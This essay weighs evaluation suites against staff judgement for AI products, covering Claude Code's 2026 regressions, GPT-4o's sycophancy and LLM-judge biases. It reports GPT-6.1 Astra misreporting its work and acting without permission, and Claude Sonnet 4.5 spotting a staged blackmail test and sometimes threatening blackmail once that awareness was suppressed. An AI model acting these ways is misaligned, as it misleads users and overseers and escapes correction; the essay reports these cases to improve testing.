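During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which is less likely to be chance than a drop in one model. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. Anthropic doesn't say whether 3% means percentage points or a relative fall. If the pass rate had been 60%, it would have dropped to 57% in the first case and 58.2% in the second.

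Ablation would also suit the team with the shortened prompt, which could restore the deleted lines one at a time to see which affect the score. But Anthropic found that the length limit hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes. OpenAI also thinks that several changes that had looked good separately combined to make GPT-4o sycophantic. Testing only individual lines could miss such an effect, so the team also has to test the whole prompt it intends to ship.

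Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but neither its evaluations nor its own use of the product initially reproduced the problems. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company's first statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic later said that users who sent specific, reproducible examples had made the fixes possible.

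The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip company AMD. On 2 April, she published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that she found Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These findings fit Anthropic's explanation fairly well, except that Laurenzo traced the decline to February, according to VentureBeat, and the first of Anthropic's three changes came in March. Claude Opus 4.6 arrived in Claude Code in February, so some of what she measured may have come from the new model. Her estimates of reasoning depth could also be wrong, or Anthropic could have missed another fault.

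User reports also miss some problems, as a Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ points out. Someone working with Claude Code directly can see a drop in quality and correct it, but when the tool runs unattended as one step in a longer process, nobody may notice until a later step fails. Complaints therefore probably understate the harm to customers who have automated the most.

In response, Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more staff use the exact public version. Changes that might lower the quality of Claude's work will also go through a waiting period and a gradual release.

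### Who was right in each case

The table separates the three Claude Code changes, because the evidence was different for each.

| Change | Suite | Staff judgement | Live data | Who was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Good results, but no test of sycophancy | Some testers felt it was slightly off | Favourable A/B tests, then bad signs after full release | The uneasy testers, though they hadn't named the fault |
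| Claude infrastructure faults, 2025 | Didn't show the decline | Spot checks didn't prevent it | Complaints, rising sharply on 29 August | Users, about the decline but not its cause |
| Claude Code: lower effort, 2026 | Slightly worse results, much faster | Thought the trade worthwhile | Complaints, but most users kept the default | The suite about the loss, users about its importance |
| Claude Code: reasoning bug, 2026 | Tests passed | Dogfooding missed it | Complaints of forgetfulness | Users |
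| Claude Code: length limit, 2026 | No loss at first, then a 3% drop in a broader set | Internal testing found no problem | General complaints, not tied to this line | The broader suite |

Staff judgement did better than the suite only for GPT-4o. That update changed the model's personality in every conversation, so experienced testers had a good chance of noticing. The routing fault initially affected fewer than one request in a hundred, and the reasoning bug appeared only after an hour's break, so even a skilled tester could easily have missed either of them.

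Live data were misleading about GPT-4o before its release but accurate about the other faults. The GPT-4o test compared average ratings and usage, while the complaints about Claude described particular failures, which engineers could investigate. A team that recorded only the average rating would have lost most of the information in those complaints.

User reports can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, but many users have to put up with it first, and the reports were often slow to produce a fix. OpenAI began reversing its update only four days after the release started, since it had given everyone the same new version at once. The routing fault lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix, and the lower effort setting stayed in place for 34 days.

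### What published failures leave out

These cases show that a suite, an A/B test and staff use can each miss a serious fault, but not how often each does, because companies publish such accounts after something has gone wrong. If a suite finds a fault before release, the team usually fixes it and has no reason to explain it publicly. Detailed accounts are rare even after failures. Anthropic said, in a passage quoted by Willison, that it doesn't typically share as much technical detail about its infrastructure as it did in its 2025 postmortem.

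Outsiders can't tell from a company's published accounts of faulty releases whether its suite stops 90% of faulty versions or 50%, unless they also know how many versions it stopped. Suppose a company prepares 100 versions with serious faults over several years. Its suite stops 90, and three of the ten that get through cause enough trouble for the company to publish an account. If the suite had stopped only 50 and the same share of the rest had led to accounts, there would be 15. In both cases, the suite would have missed the fault described in every account.

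The same selection makes testers and users look more reliable in these accounts than they would in a full record of their complaints. A company has little reason to report that some testers disliked an update that everyone else came to love, or that users complained about a decline that hadn't happened. Such complaints do occur. Anthropic couldn't at first tell complaints about a real decline from normal variation, and Chen and colleagues found that people became harder to please even when the models stayed the same.

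Companies also choose what to include in their accounts. Anthropic says it discarded Claude's old reasoning to make sessions faster and cheaper for users to resume, but a commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the real aim was to cut the company's own costs. Outsiders can check release dates and sometimes the product's behaviour, but not why staff made a decision or which test results they had at the time.

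Internal tests have stopped at least one prominent release. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. OpenAI confirmed the decision and said that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

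*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as people want it to. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. A company that looked only at usefulness would probably have released it.

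The decision contrasts with the one over GPT-4o. In spring 2025, OpenAI used its deception evaluations mainly to track progress, not to block releases. By 2026, it had an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series. OpenAI had also slowed Astra's release in August after internal evaluations couldn't rule out critical cyberattack abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

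Neither case shows much about how often suites catch ordinary declines in quality, such as colder condolence letters. Holding back a dangerous model makes news and can improve a company's reputation. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, wrote that OpenAI deserved a fair bit of credit for doing so. Rejecting a prompt edit that fails a suite gets no such attention, although teams probably do this far more often.

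A decision to stop a release is also harder to check than a decision to go ahead with one. OpenAI learned that it had been wrong about the GPT-4o update once people used it. The public never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can observe how much harm it would have done, or whether the danger was smaller than the tests indicated.

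## The case for relying on judgement and the replies to it

Published accounts of failures can't show which method deserves the most trust, so people who prefer judgement to evaluation suites rely mainly on general arguments and on successful products, especially Claude Code. In May 2025 its lead engineer, Boris Cherny, explained in Latent Space's *Claude Code* how the team chose the agent's method for finding relevant code. Early versions looked up passages in an index of the project's files, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The team replaced it with agentic search, in which the model runs ordinary search commands for as many rounds as it needs. Cherny said agentic search did better "by a lot". When the host asked on what benchmark, he answered, "There's some internal benchmarks also, but mostly vibes."

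The case for relying on judgement combines five claims. Nobody can list the qualities of an open-ended product in advance. A score hides what the suite leaves out, so it creates false confidence. New models soon make the work of building a suite worthless. People who build a product and use it every day find faults before a suite reveals them. Finally, successful teams have relied on judgement. These claims rest on different premises, so a team can accept some and reject others.

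### Quality that nobody can list in advance

*Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't* argues that numbers rarely capture a system's "vibe" and that quality becomes obvious while a team is building the product. Its writer runs AgentOps, a start-up that raised money to sell evals. The reasoning is that users may ask for almost anything, but a suite tests only the requests and criteria somebody wrote down, so it misses much of what makes the product good or bad. If so, a high score is weak evidence of a good product.

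Advocates of suites accept most of this. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Khan points out that coding requests are effectively unlimited, so a suite can only approximate the work. Shreya Shankar, whose study found criteria drift, said in a September 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast, *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, that even experienced builders cannot set all their criteria in advance.

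But a suite doesn't have to contain every request, just as an opinion poll doesn't have to question every voter. If the team draws its tasks at random from real conversations, the score estimates quality on requests the team didn't foresee. The objection is stronger against made-up tasks, which may be all a team has before launch. Maggie Konstanty, who works on food-ordering agents at the internet company Prosus, warns in MLOps.community's *It's 2026, and We're Still Talking Evals* (2026) that suites of such tasks don't last long.

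A person testing the product by hand covers even fewer requests. Aishwarya Naresh Reganti and Kiriti Badam, in O'Reilly's *Evals Are Not All You Need*, give the example of a support bot that handles 5,000 conversations a day and succeeds in 95% of them. It still fails 250 times a day, more than a team can review by hand.

Judgement does better than evals when criteria are undefined, because a tester can notice that a condolence letter is cold before anyone has defined "cold". But testers' reactions have to be a good guide to quality. The head of AgentOps describes a company whose AI edits videos. To rank its outputs, the company would need experienced video editors, who all disagree about what quality means. The essay presents this as a reason not to expect much from evals, but it is just as much a reason to doubt an engineer's verdict. If experts disagree, a single tester gives only one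 of the possible answers, and nobody sees the disagreement.

Some qualities that seem to need taste are easy to specify. In *Eval Theatre*, Steve (2026) recounts how the product coach Teresa Torres tested an AI that helps people plan customer interviews. It sometimes suggested questions that were too general, such as asking about someone's typical morning. Torres realised that these questions nearly always contained words like "usually" and "typically", and a short piece of code that looked for those words caught almost everything a human reviewer did. The argument for judgement is strongest for qualities that people recognise consistently but can't describe, which may include warmth.

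The head of AgentOps doesn't reject all testing either. A consumer goods company wanted to try out product ideas on simulated shoppers instead of real ones. The essay proposes checking whether this works by asking both groups the same questions and comparing their answers with a standard statistical test. This comparison is a product eval, although it needs only a spreadsheet. The essay's criticism is directed at ready-made scores for things like "toxicity" and the companies that sell them.

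### A score that hides what it misses

The false-confidence argument goes further, and Steve concludes from it that a suite that measures the wrong thing is worse than none. The argument is about how people react to a score. A team that sees its score rise as it fixes the failures it knows about may stop looking for others, while a team with no suite knows that it hasn't measured quality, so it reads replies and listens to users.

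People who favour suites also report that scores can mislead. Husain calls generic metrics "worse than useless" in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, because they give teams a false sense of progress. Konstanty argues that a claim of 95% accuracy is almost no guide to whether an agent works in real use. Steve describes a support chatbot whose scores depended on keywords and on how many documents it cited. An AI agent auditing the chatbot concluded that neither measure showed whether customers were getting help. When it replaced them with an LLM judge that graded relevance, accuracy and helpfulness, problems appeared immediately.

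A passing result can mislead even when the test covers the right behaviour. Steve recounts an Anthropic experiment that put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged situation designed to tempt it into blackmail. The model behaved well, but its internal activity showed that it represented the situation as fictional. When the researchers suppressed the activity associated with recognising a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Steve doubts this matters much for an ordinary business product, but he considers it a vivid example of how a test always differs from real use.

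A rough calculation shows what this is an argument against. Suppose that 10 of a company's next 100 versions have a serious fault, and that testers would stop five of these and a narrow suite would stop two. Suppose also that neither would stop a good version, and that the suite is as likely to stop the faulty versions that testers miss as the ones they catch.

| Checks before release | Faulty versions released |
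|---|---|
| Testers only | 5 |
| Narrow suite only | 8 |
| Testers and narrow suite | 4 |

Adding the narrow suite helps a little. It can be worse than having no suite, but only if the company relies on it instead of the testers.

The company can also misread a pass. If it uses only the narrow suite, 98 versions pass and eight of them are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a serious fault from 10% to about 8%. With a broader suite that stopped eight of the ten faulty versions, a pass would lower it to about 2%. The company will be overconfident if it treats a pass on the narrow suite like a pass on the broader one, or treats either as proof that a version has no serious fault.

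Part of the argument therefore survives, though it doesn't defeat suites as such. A team with an open-ended product can't tell from the suite alone whether it stops 20% of serious faults or 80%. Steve suggests putting an old fault back on purpose to see whether the score drops. This check takes little effort, but it covers only faults the team already knows about. For faults it doesn't know about, the team has to count the serious ones that users and staff find after release and check how many the suite had flagged.

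It is much less certain how often a good score makes teams relax. Steve's account is based on a summer of reading, and OpenAI's decision about GPT-4o is a single case. The good results that outweighed the testers' unease in that case came from A/B tests as well as evaluation suites.

### False confidence from vibes

Impressions can also create unjustified confidence, as they did for the programmers in METR's trial who thought AI had saved them time. Someone who has thirty good conversations with the shortened prompt can easily miss an uncommon fault. In the conversation with Shankar on Lenny's Podcast, Husain called dogfooding "a dangerous one", because many people who say they do it don't use the product intensively enough to learn from it. A team that approves a release because "everyone has been using it for a week" may know as little about its quality as a team with a narrow suite.

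After a fault gets through, a team can correct false confidence in an evaluation suite more easily than false confidence in an engineer's judgement, because anyone can search the suite's tasks and see that none tested for the fault. If an engineer said that the new version felt better, there may be no record of what they tried, so nobody can tell whether they missed the fault or never had a chance to see it. But people in a meeting probably trust a score more than a feeling, which makes a misleading score harder to argue against at the time.

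### Whether new models waste the effort

Supporters of judgement also argue that suites take a lot of work and soon go out of date. Olshansky quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that he probably spent a third of his time at Tesla on evals, another third on data and the rest on everything else. *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that the difficulty of evaluating products that write free text slows progress. Developers release new models every few months, and tasks chosen for the old model's weaknesses may reveal little about the new one. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review start-up that was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests gave the model a single attempt at each task and missed its improvement on longer work, so the company had to build new tests.

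Ankur Goyal, who runs the evals company Braintrust, draws the opposite conclusion in *Evals are the new PRD*. (A PRD, or product requirements document, sets out what a product should do.) Goyal argues that the model and the software around it may change within weeks, but a record of what users are trying to do stays useful. Anthropic reports that teams without evals need weeks to test a new model, while teams with them can upgrade in days. Cat Wu told Willison that the Claude Code team also uses its suites for upgrades, running all of them on a new model to check that it is strictly better than the old one before switching.

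Which side is right depends on how much of a suite stays useful when the model changes. Suppose a suite takes 30 working days to build and cuts the time needed to check a new model from 15 days to three. If upkeep takes two days for each new model, the team saves ten days per model and makes up the building time after three models. If half the tasks become useless each time and replacing them takes 15 days, the team never makes up that time. Tasks that record what users need should stay useful much longer than tasks aimed at one model's quirks.

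The argument that suites take too much work also assumes that relying on judgement takes little. But most of the work of evaluation is reading outputs, as the hamel.dev guide notes, and a careful team would have to do that even without a suite. Shankar automates only part of the work. Many faults disappear once somebody adds the missing instruction to the prompt, so Shankar usually ends up with four to seven LLM judges per product, for the faults that persist.

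Even people who think evaluation suites are worthwhile can find them hard to build. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, Willison calls a robust approach to evals the most important difference between reliable AI systems and ones that people build and hope will work. Yet in July 2026 he told Wu that he still didn't have a great feel for testing whether a change to a system prompt had improved a product, which is the most basic kind of product eval.

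### Builders who use what they build

Claude Code's history is good evidence that people who build a tool for themselves can learn quickly whether it is useful. Cherny started it as an experiment and gave it first to the core team, then to all of Anthropic's engineers and researchers. The chart of daily users inside the company was "vertical" for days. Wu told Latent Space in 2025 that most of the team's plans came from people building what they wished the product had.

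Relying on judgement works if the builders resemble the users, use the product constantly and can tell a good result from a bad one. Husain thinks coding tools meet these conditions, because developers read the code all day and know whether it is good. Such a team needs less data and less outside feedback. But Husain thinks it is a mistake to generalise from coding agents, which were among the first AI products to become popular. Shankar's counterexample is medicine, since doctors don't want an AI to give them wrong advice so that they can help improve it.

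Goyal describes this as distance from the end user. Anthropic employs the people who train the model, those who build the agent and those who use it, so a complaint quickly reaches someone who can act on it. Goyal's parents are doctors, and Goyal understands almost nothing when they talk about their work. A suite gives doctors, product managers and engineers a shared record of what a good answer looks like. A company needs that record more when its engineers can't judge the answers themselves.

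The chat assistant with the shortened prompt falls in between. Its staff can judge a recipe, but few can spot a subtle mistake in medical or legal advice. They might quickly notice that the assistant has become curt but miss that its advice about medicines has got worse.

Even expert users can misjudge what other experts want. Wu told Willison about a feature called remote control, which lets people direct Claude Code on their computer from a phone. Wu, who could start tasks from the phone and run them on Anthropic's servers, saw little need for it. After the release, many users said they left their laptop plugged in every night and controlled it from the couch. The team is now developing the feature further.

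### What Claude Code's success shows

By September 2025, people were citing Claude Code as proof that a team could do without evals. Lenny Rachitsky, the host of Lenny's Podcast, recalled one of Claude Code's senior engineers saying on a podcast that the team relied on vibes instead of evals. Goyal's interviewer said that a tweet on the subject by swyx, a co-host of Latent Space, had led managers to question staff who had been promoting evals. Goyal called the tweet factually wrong, because employees were using the product and probably giving feedback on it, which Goyal counts as evaluation.

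Cherny's remark to Latent Space supports less than this. It was about one decision, for which the team also had some benchmark results, and Cherny gave other reasons for the choice. An index goes out of date as the code changes, and it has to be stored somewhere that attackers might reach. Agentic search avoids both problems, although it takes more time and tokens. The team might reasonably have chosen it even if the two methods had worked equally well. If the difference was as large as Cherny remembered, a few tries could have been enough to see it.

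According to Anthropic's account, published in January 2026, its team first improved Claude Code quickly using feedback from employees and customers. The team then added evals for narrow areas, such as conciseness and file edits, and later for more complicated behaviours, such as over-engineering.

According to Wu, by July 2026 the team was using some external suites and a larger number of internal ones. These mainly test ability. Claude gets a full description of a task and all the code, and the suite checks whether it fixes the bugs and passes the tests. The team was also writing behavioural evals for annoying habits, such as stopping partway through a job to ask whether to continue. It ranked users' complaints by importance and worked down the list. Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar said that cutting the system prompt by 80% also took "a bunch of evals".

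Dogfooding and judgement still play a part. A new feature is released only if enough employees keep using it, and a designated person must approve any change to the system prompt. Even so, Wu denied being completely confident that such changes improve the product.

Claude Code is no longer an example of a team relying on vibes alone, but this history doesn't show that the early approach was a mistake. Anthropic says that teams can get surprisingly far with manual testing, dogfooding and intuition, and that early on the effect of each change is often obvious. A large evaluation suite might have slowed down an experiment that nobody yet knew would succeed.

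It also doesn't show that the suites made Claude Code better. The models improved greatly over the same period, and the faults of spring 2026 reached users after the team had begun to add suites. The most plausible explanation for the shift is Goyal's, that vibe checks stop being enough once a product has many users and many people are changing it. But the team may also have added suites because it now had the resources, or because the rest of the industry was adding them.

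The makers of other successful products use or recommend evaluations. Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026) reports that Replit, whose agent builds apps from descriptions, uses a loop of offline and online evaluation and has its own benchmark for whether the apps work. Pesok's *Evals Are Not Unit Tests* explains how Vercel builds evals into the release process for v0, a similar product. In TWIML AI's *Vibe Coding's Uncanny Valley with Alexandre Pesant*, Pesant, of the app builder Lovable, argues for robust evaluations. The team behind Bolt, also an app builder, spent three months building a suite, but only after its agent had become popular.

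A list of successes can't show which method works better, because people rarely hear about the products that relied on vibes, or on suites, and failed. Opinion about individual products also changes too fast to be a good guide. When Rachitsky spoke to Shankar and Husain, users were reportedly switching from Claude Code to OpenAI's Codex, whose team was known for favouring evals. Anyone who had cited Claude Code as evidence for vibes would then have had to count Codex as evidence for suites.

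### Shankar's reply

Shankar begins the reply to the Claude Code example by saying that everyone is on the same side, but that some people define evals too narrowly, for instance as unit tests. Others built an LLM judge, discovered late that it didn't agree with them, and turned against evals altogether. Shankar sympathises with them, and also opposes judges that grade on a numerical scale of agreement or quality.

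Shankar then argues that Claude Code depends on other people's tests. Anthropic had already evaluated the underlying models on many coding benchmarks, so the product team could start from a model known to write good code. A team that builds on such a model needs less evidence of its own that the model can fix a bug. The Lenny's Podcast episode *Anthropic's first technical PM on token maxing, the jagged edge* counts an "eval-driven development loop" among the bets behind Claude's success.

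This is a good reason not to credit vibes with all of Claude Code's early success, but the model's benchmarks provide only part of the testing a product needs. They don't test the product's own prompt, and Husain said in the same conversation that general benchmarks tend not to correlate with product evals. Both points can be true because a coding benchmark sets tasks like those of a coding agent, whereas an exam such as MMLU has little in common with handing a customer over to a human. For the chat assistant, the model's benchmarks include useful tests of mathematics but probably very few of writing condolence letters.

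Shankar argues that dogfooding is itself evaluation when a team learns from it systematically, through error analysis. In error analysis, people read outputs, note what went wrong and sort the problems into types so that they can fix the most important ones first. Shankar guessed that the Claude Code team tracked how many people used the product and how long their chats were, and that staff reported anything odd to the developer responsible. In Shankar's view, that developer was then doing error analysis without calling it that. "All of this is evals," Shankar said, while admitting to not knowing what the team did. In a later account, Anthropic confirmed that staff feedback drove the early work but did not say how systematically the team analysed it.

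If evals are defined this broadly, the claim that every team needs them is hard to dispute but less useful. Goyal goes further and counts every vibe check as an eval in which the scoring function is "your brain". By that definition, the team with the shortened prompt could follow the advice by chatting with the assistant for an hour. This leaves open the practical question of whether the team also needs stored tasks and a scoring rule to compare versions.

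Shankar answers that working without a formal suite can succeed when other people's tests already cover the task well, or when the builders are experts who use the product constantly and know how to analyse what they see. Shankar thinks people at Anthropic have those skills and most people building AI products don't yet. The skills can be learned, but until then "we just use vibes" is bad advice for beginners, who may not realise how much analysis the experts are doing.

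This is the most useful part of the reply, because it predicts where vibe checks should fail. They should work better for a coding tool than for a clinical one, and better for engineers building for themselves than for a team whose users do other jobs. Shankar supports this with examples but doesn't compare many teams. By this reasoning, the team with the chat assistant should have an evaluation suite, since its users are unlike its staff and existing tests cover much of the work poorly.

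### The Goyal and Ubl debate

In December 2025, Latent Space published *The Great Evals Debate*, in which Goyal and Malte Ubl of Vercel debated whether coding agents really use evals or mostly rely on intuition. *The Great Evals Debate* treats vibes, suites and A/B tests as feedback loops that differ in how much effort they take and how much a team learns from them. A good team deliberately chooses how much effort to put into each and keeps checking whether that effort is worthwhile. Cherny's choice of search method fits this view, since a laborious test would have added little if the difference was obvious.

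Another reply in the debate was that teams inside AI companies can improve the product and the model together, whereas most developers have to take the model as it is. If the model keeps doing something annoying, the Claude Code team can ask colleagues at Anthropic to train it differently. An outside team has to work around the problem and check again with every new model. So even if vibes were enough for Claude Code, another company couldn't assume they would be enough for its own product.

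Another theme was that offline evaluation works best when it starts with real use. The team finds a failure in its logs, reproduces it offline, tries to fix it and tests the new version on other cases as well, rather than trying to write a complete set of ideal answers in advance. The tests should describe the user's problem rather than how the software currently solves it. For example, a test that required Claude Code to use an index would have failed agentic search even if it found the right code.

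### Evals or production monitoring

This way of working makes it hard to treat suites and live data as alternatives. According to Steve, Badam calls the choice between evals and production monitoring a false dichotomy and sees no reason to trust either extreme. Badam and Reganti's article in O'Reilly explains that a team needs both because tests before release show how the product handles situations the team anticipated, while monitoring after release reveals situations it didn't, such as customers who mix Spanish with English or ask for a partial refund on a bundle. The team then adds what it learned to its tests and stops running tests that no longer inform its decisions.

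Live experiments also depend on someone having studied the failures first. Shankar has seen many teams run A/B tests on problems they had only imagined. When they read the conversations, they found different ones, such as awkward hand-offs from the AI to a person.

Even if the choice is a false one, a small team can't do everything and must still decide how much effort to put into each method. LangWatch's *Are evals dead?* suggests that a team can rely mostly on A/B tests, with a few evals as basic checks, if its product has plenty of traffic and mistakes do little harm. A team whose product has few users or could make serious mistakes has to find more of the faults before release. The chat assistant may need both approaches, because a dull recipe does the user little harm but a wrong dose could do a lot.

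### What the participants sell

Many of the people in this dispute earn money from one side of it. Shankar and Husain teach a paid course on evals that more than 2,000 people had taken by the time of their episode, including many teams at OpenAI and Anthropic. Rachitsky called it the highest-grossing course on the teaching site Maven. Goyal's company has about 100 employees and many hundreds of customers, including Vercel, Ubl's employer. LangWatch sells evaluation tools. Reganti runs the consultancy LevelUp Labs, according to O'Reilly. Badam works on Codex at OpenAI and teaches a course with Reganti, according to Lenny's Podcast. Cherny and Wu speak for a product that Anthropic sells.

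These interests don't make anyone wrong, and it isn't always obvious which view they favour. The head of AgentOps seems to argue against the company's own business, but also claims in the essay that start-ups which raise money to sell evals really sell logging, and lists logging among the things teams need. Husain's attack on generic metrics hurts companies that sell dashboards, but it also helps to sell a course on doing the work by hand.

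It makes sense to give less weight to claims that suit the speaker and can't be checked. Shankar says that product teams that use evals well keep quiet about it because their evals are a competitive advantage. That may be true, but it would also explain away a lack of evidence. Claims that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. LangWatch would sell more tools if it told everyone to use evals. Anthropic would benefit if customers believed that its tests caught every bad change to Claude Code's prompt, but Wu told them that the tests didn't.

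## Turning informal judgement into tests that can be checked

Both sides of the dispute tend to agree that a team should start from what users actually did. Husain and Shankar teach a method that starts there and turns what an experienced reader notices into tests that other people can rerun and check. Suppose an online shop has a support assistant that looks up orders, issues refunds and hands difficult cases to human staff. Customers call it "annoying", and the team wants to know what they mean and whether the next version is better.

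### From sessions to failure types

The team gathers about 100 sessions covering different kinds of customers and requests. Someone who understands the customers, such as the head of support, reads at least 30 of them and writes a free-text note about anything that made the assistant less useful. hamel.dev advises against a checklist at this stage, because reviewers ticking off items overlook problems that aren't on it. It also suggests leaving the causes for later. If the assistant says an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reviewer notes the missing link even if the assistant has no way to fetch one.

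After those 30 sessions, an AI agent can search the rest for similar problems, and the head of support accepts or rejects each suggestion. If the agent starts earlier, its guesses can bias the reader. Reading continues until new sessions stop revealing new kinds of failure.

The team then sorts the notes into groups. A language model can propose the groups, but it may merge problems that need different fixes. For example, it might group "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under "login issues". For the support assistant, the groups might look like this.

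| Failure type | Typical note | Sessions out of 100 | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't hand over | "Asked for a person twice, got more tips" | 16 | Build an LLM judge |
| No tracking link | "Says it shipped, no link" | 12 | Connect the assistant to the courier's data |
| Repeats questions | "Order number was in the first message" | 9 | Add an instruction to the prompt |
| Wrong refund | "Refunded the delivery fee twice" | 3 | Check the amount with code |

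Only one of the four justifies an LLM judge, which needs labels and weekly upkeep. The prompt already includes instructions on when the assistant should hand over, but the assistant often doesn't.

The counts help the team to set priorities, but they aren't failure rates, because the team chose the sessions for variety.

### Writing the criterion and labelling examples

Next, the team writes a pass-or-fail rule. A session might fail if the customer asks for a person, disputes a charge or reports an injury, and the assistant's next reply doesn't offer a handover. The head of support labels sessions by this rule and finds some that it doesn't clearly cover. For example, a customer who types "this is useless" may or may not be asking for a person. The head of support decides how to label the case, adds it to the rule and relabels any earlier sessions affected by the change. A few rounds of this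 are normal, because people's criteria change as they grade.

For most companies, hamel.dev recommends giving a single expert the final say. If several people label sessions, they should first work independently and then discuss the ones they disagree on. It is very sceptical of outsourcing the labelling to an outside firm, because the firm's staff don't know the product. It is more open to hiring people with the right expertise, as AnkiHub did when it hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate a system that answers from medical material.

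Even taste can be turned into a test. Lenny's Newsletter's *How Braintrust uses AI agents, evals, and CI to ship better software* describes how Goyal turned the taste of a designer named David into a repeatable eval, so that quality didn't depend on one person. Such a test also copies that person's blind spots, so if David doesn't mind small print, the eval won't flag it.

### How an LLM judge works and what sways it

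An LLM judge grades a session by reading the rule, a few labelled examples and the relevant part of the conversation, then writing a short explanation and a verdict. Because the verdict is generated text, it can depend on features unrelated to the rule. hamel.dev recommends a separate judge for each type of failure, because a judge that looks for many faults at once is harder to match to human labels.

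A judge can also choose the better of two replies, but the order in which it sees them may affect its choice. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four families of open models released in 2024. Swapping the two replies changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Newer judges are much less affected. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) measured how many more verdicts changed after a swap than when the judge saw the same prompt again. The difference was 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 for two judges from 2024, and 6 or fewer for each of five judges from 2026.

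Running a judge twice with the answers in the same order won't reveal position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, a study of 21 judges, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found two that gave almost the same verdicts on every run but favoured one position by more than 10 percentage points. The team should therefore ask for each verdict in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie, or send it to a person. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that verdicts which changed with the order had matched the reference answer only 47–51% of the time, close to chance, compared with 60–69% for stable verdicts.

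Early judges were known for preferring long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict, while *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges still favoured longer answers and one, Claude Sonnet 4, favoured shorter ones. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five 2026 judges rejected the padded answer too often. This isn't always a fault, since customers may dislike padding too. But if a new prompt makes the assistant wordier, its score could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to handovers. The team can check for this by padding some good replies and grading them again.

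Tone still affects judges' verdicts, which matters for a support assistant that deals with upset customers. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. When the better answer was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 LLM judges had a similar weakness. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

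Judges may also favour text by their own model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors, then rank all eight answers with their sources hidden. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked it. All eight models favoured their own answers in this way, with or without a rubric. This compares the judges with each other, not with doctors, so it doesn't show which judges were right.

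Familiarity may partly explain why AI judges favour models from their own family. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave such models 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. The effect shrank by 61% once the researchers accounted for how predictable the text was to the judge.

Another explanation is that judges guess on questions they can't answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's votes for its own inferior answers with its votes for other models' inferior answers to the same questions. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 39.1% of being better, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Guessing explains the medical results less well, because it would move strong answers down as well as weak ones up, yet all eight judges moved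 their own answers up.

Self-preference matters to the support team mainly when the team is choosing between models from different companies. If it is comparing two prompts for one model, that model wrote both sets of replies, so the preference should mostly cancel out. According to hamel.dev, it is usually fine for the same model to write and to judge if the judge makes narrow pass-or-fail decisions that match human labels. The team should still hide from the judge which version produced each reply. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as someone else's, regardless of who had produced it.

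### Checking the judge against people

How often a judge agrees with an expert is a poor measure of the judge's quality. If 10% of sessions fail, a judge that passes everything agrees with the expert 90% of the time but catches none of the failures. Norman and colleagues found that judges with about 85% agreement on one well-known benchmark scored about 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That gap probably exists partly because the 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie.

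The team should measure the share of real failures that the judge catches and the share of good sessions that it clears. hamel.dev suggests using at least 50 failures and 50 good sessions. The team can put 10–20% of these examples in the judge's prompt, use about half of the rest to improve the judge, and keep the other half for a final test, since a judge can overfit to the examples used to design it. A published ranking of judges can't replace this check. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on one benchmark and twentieth on another.

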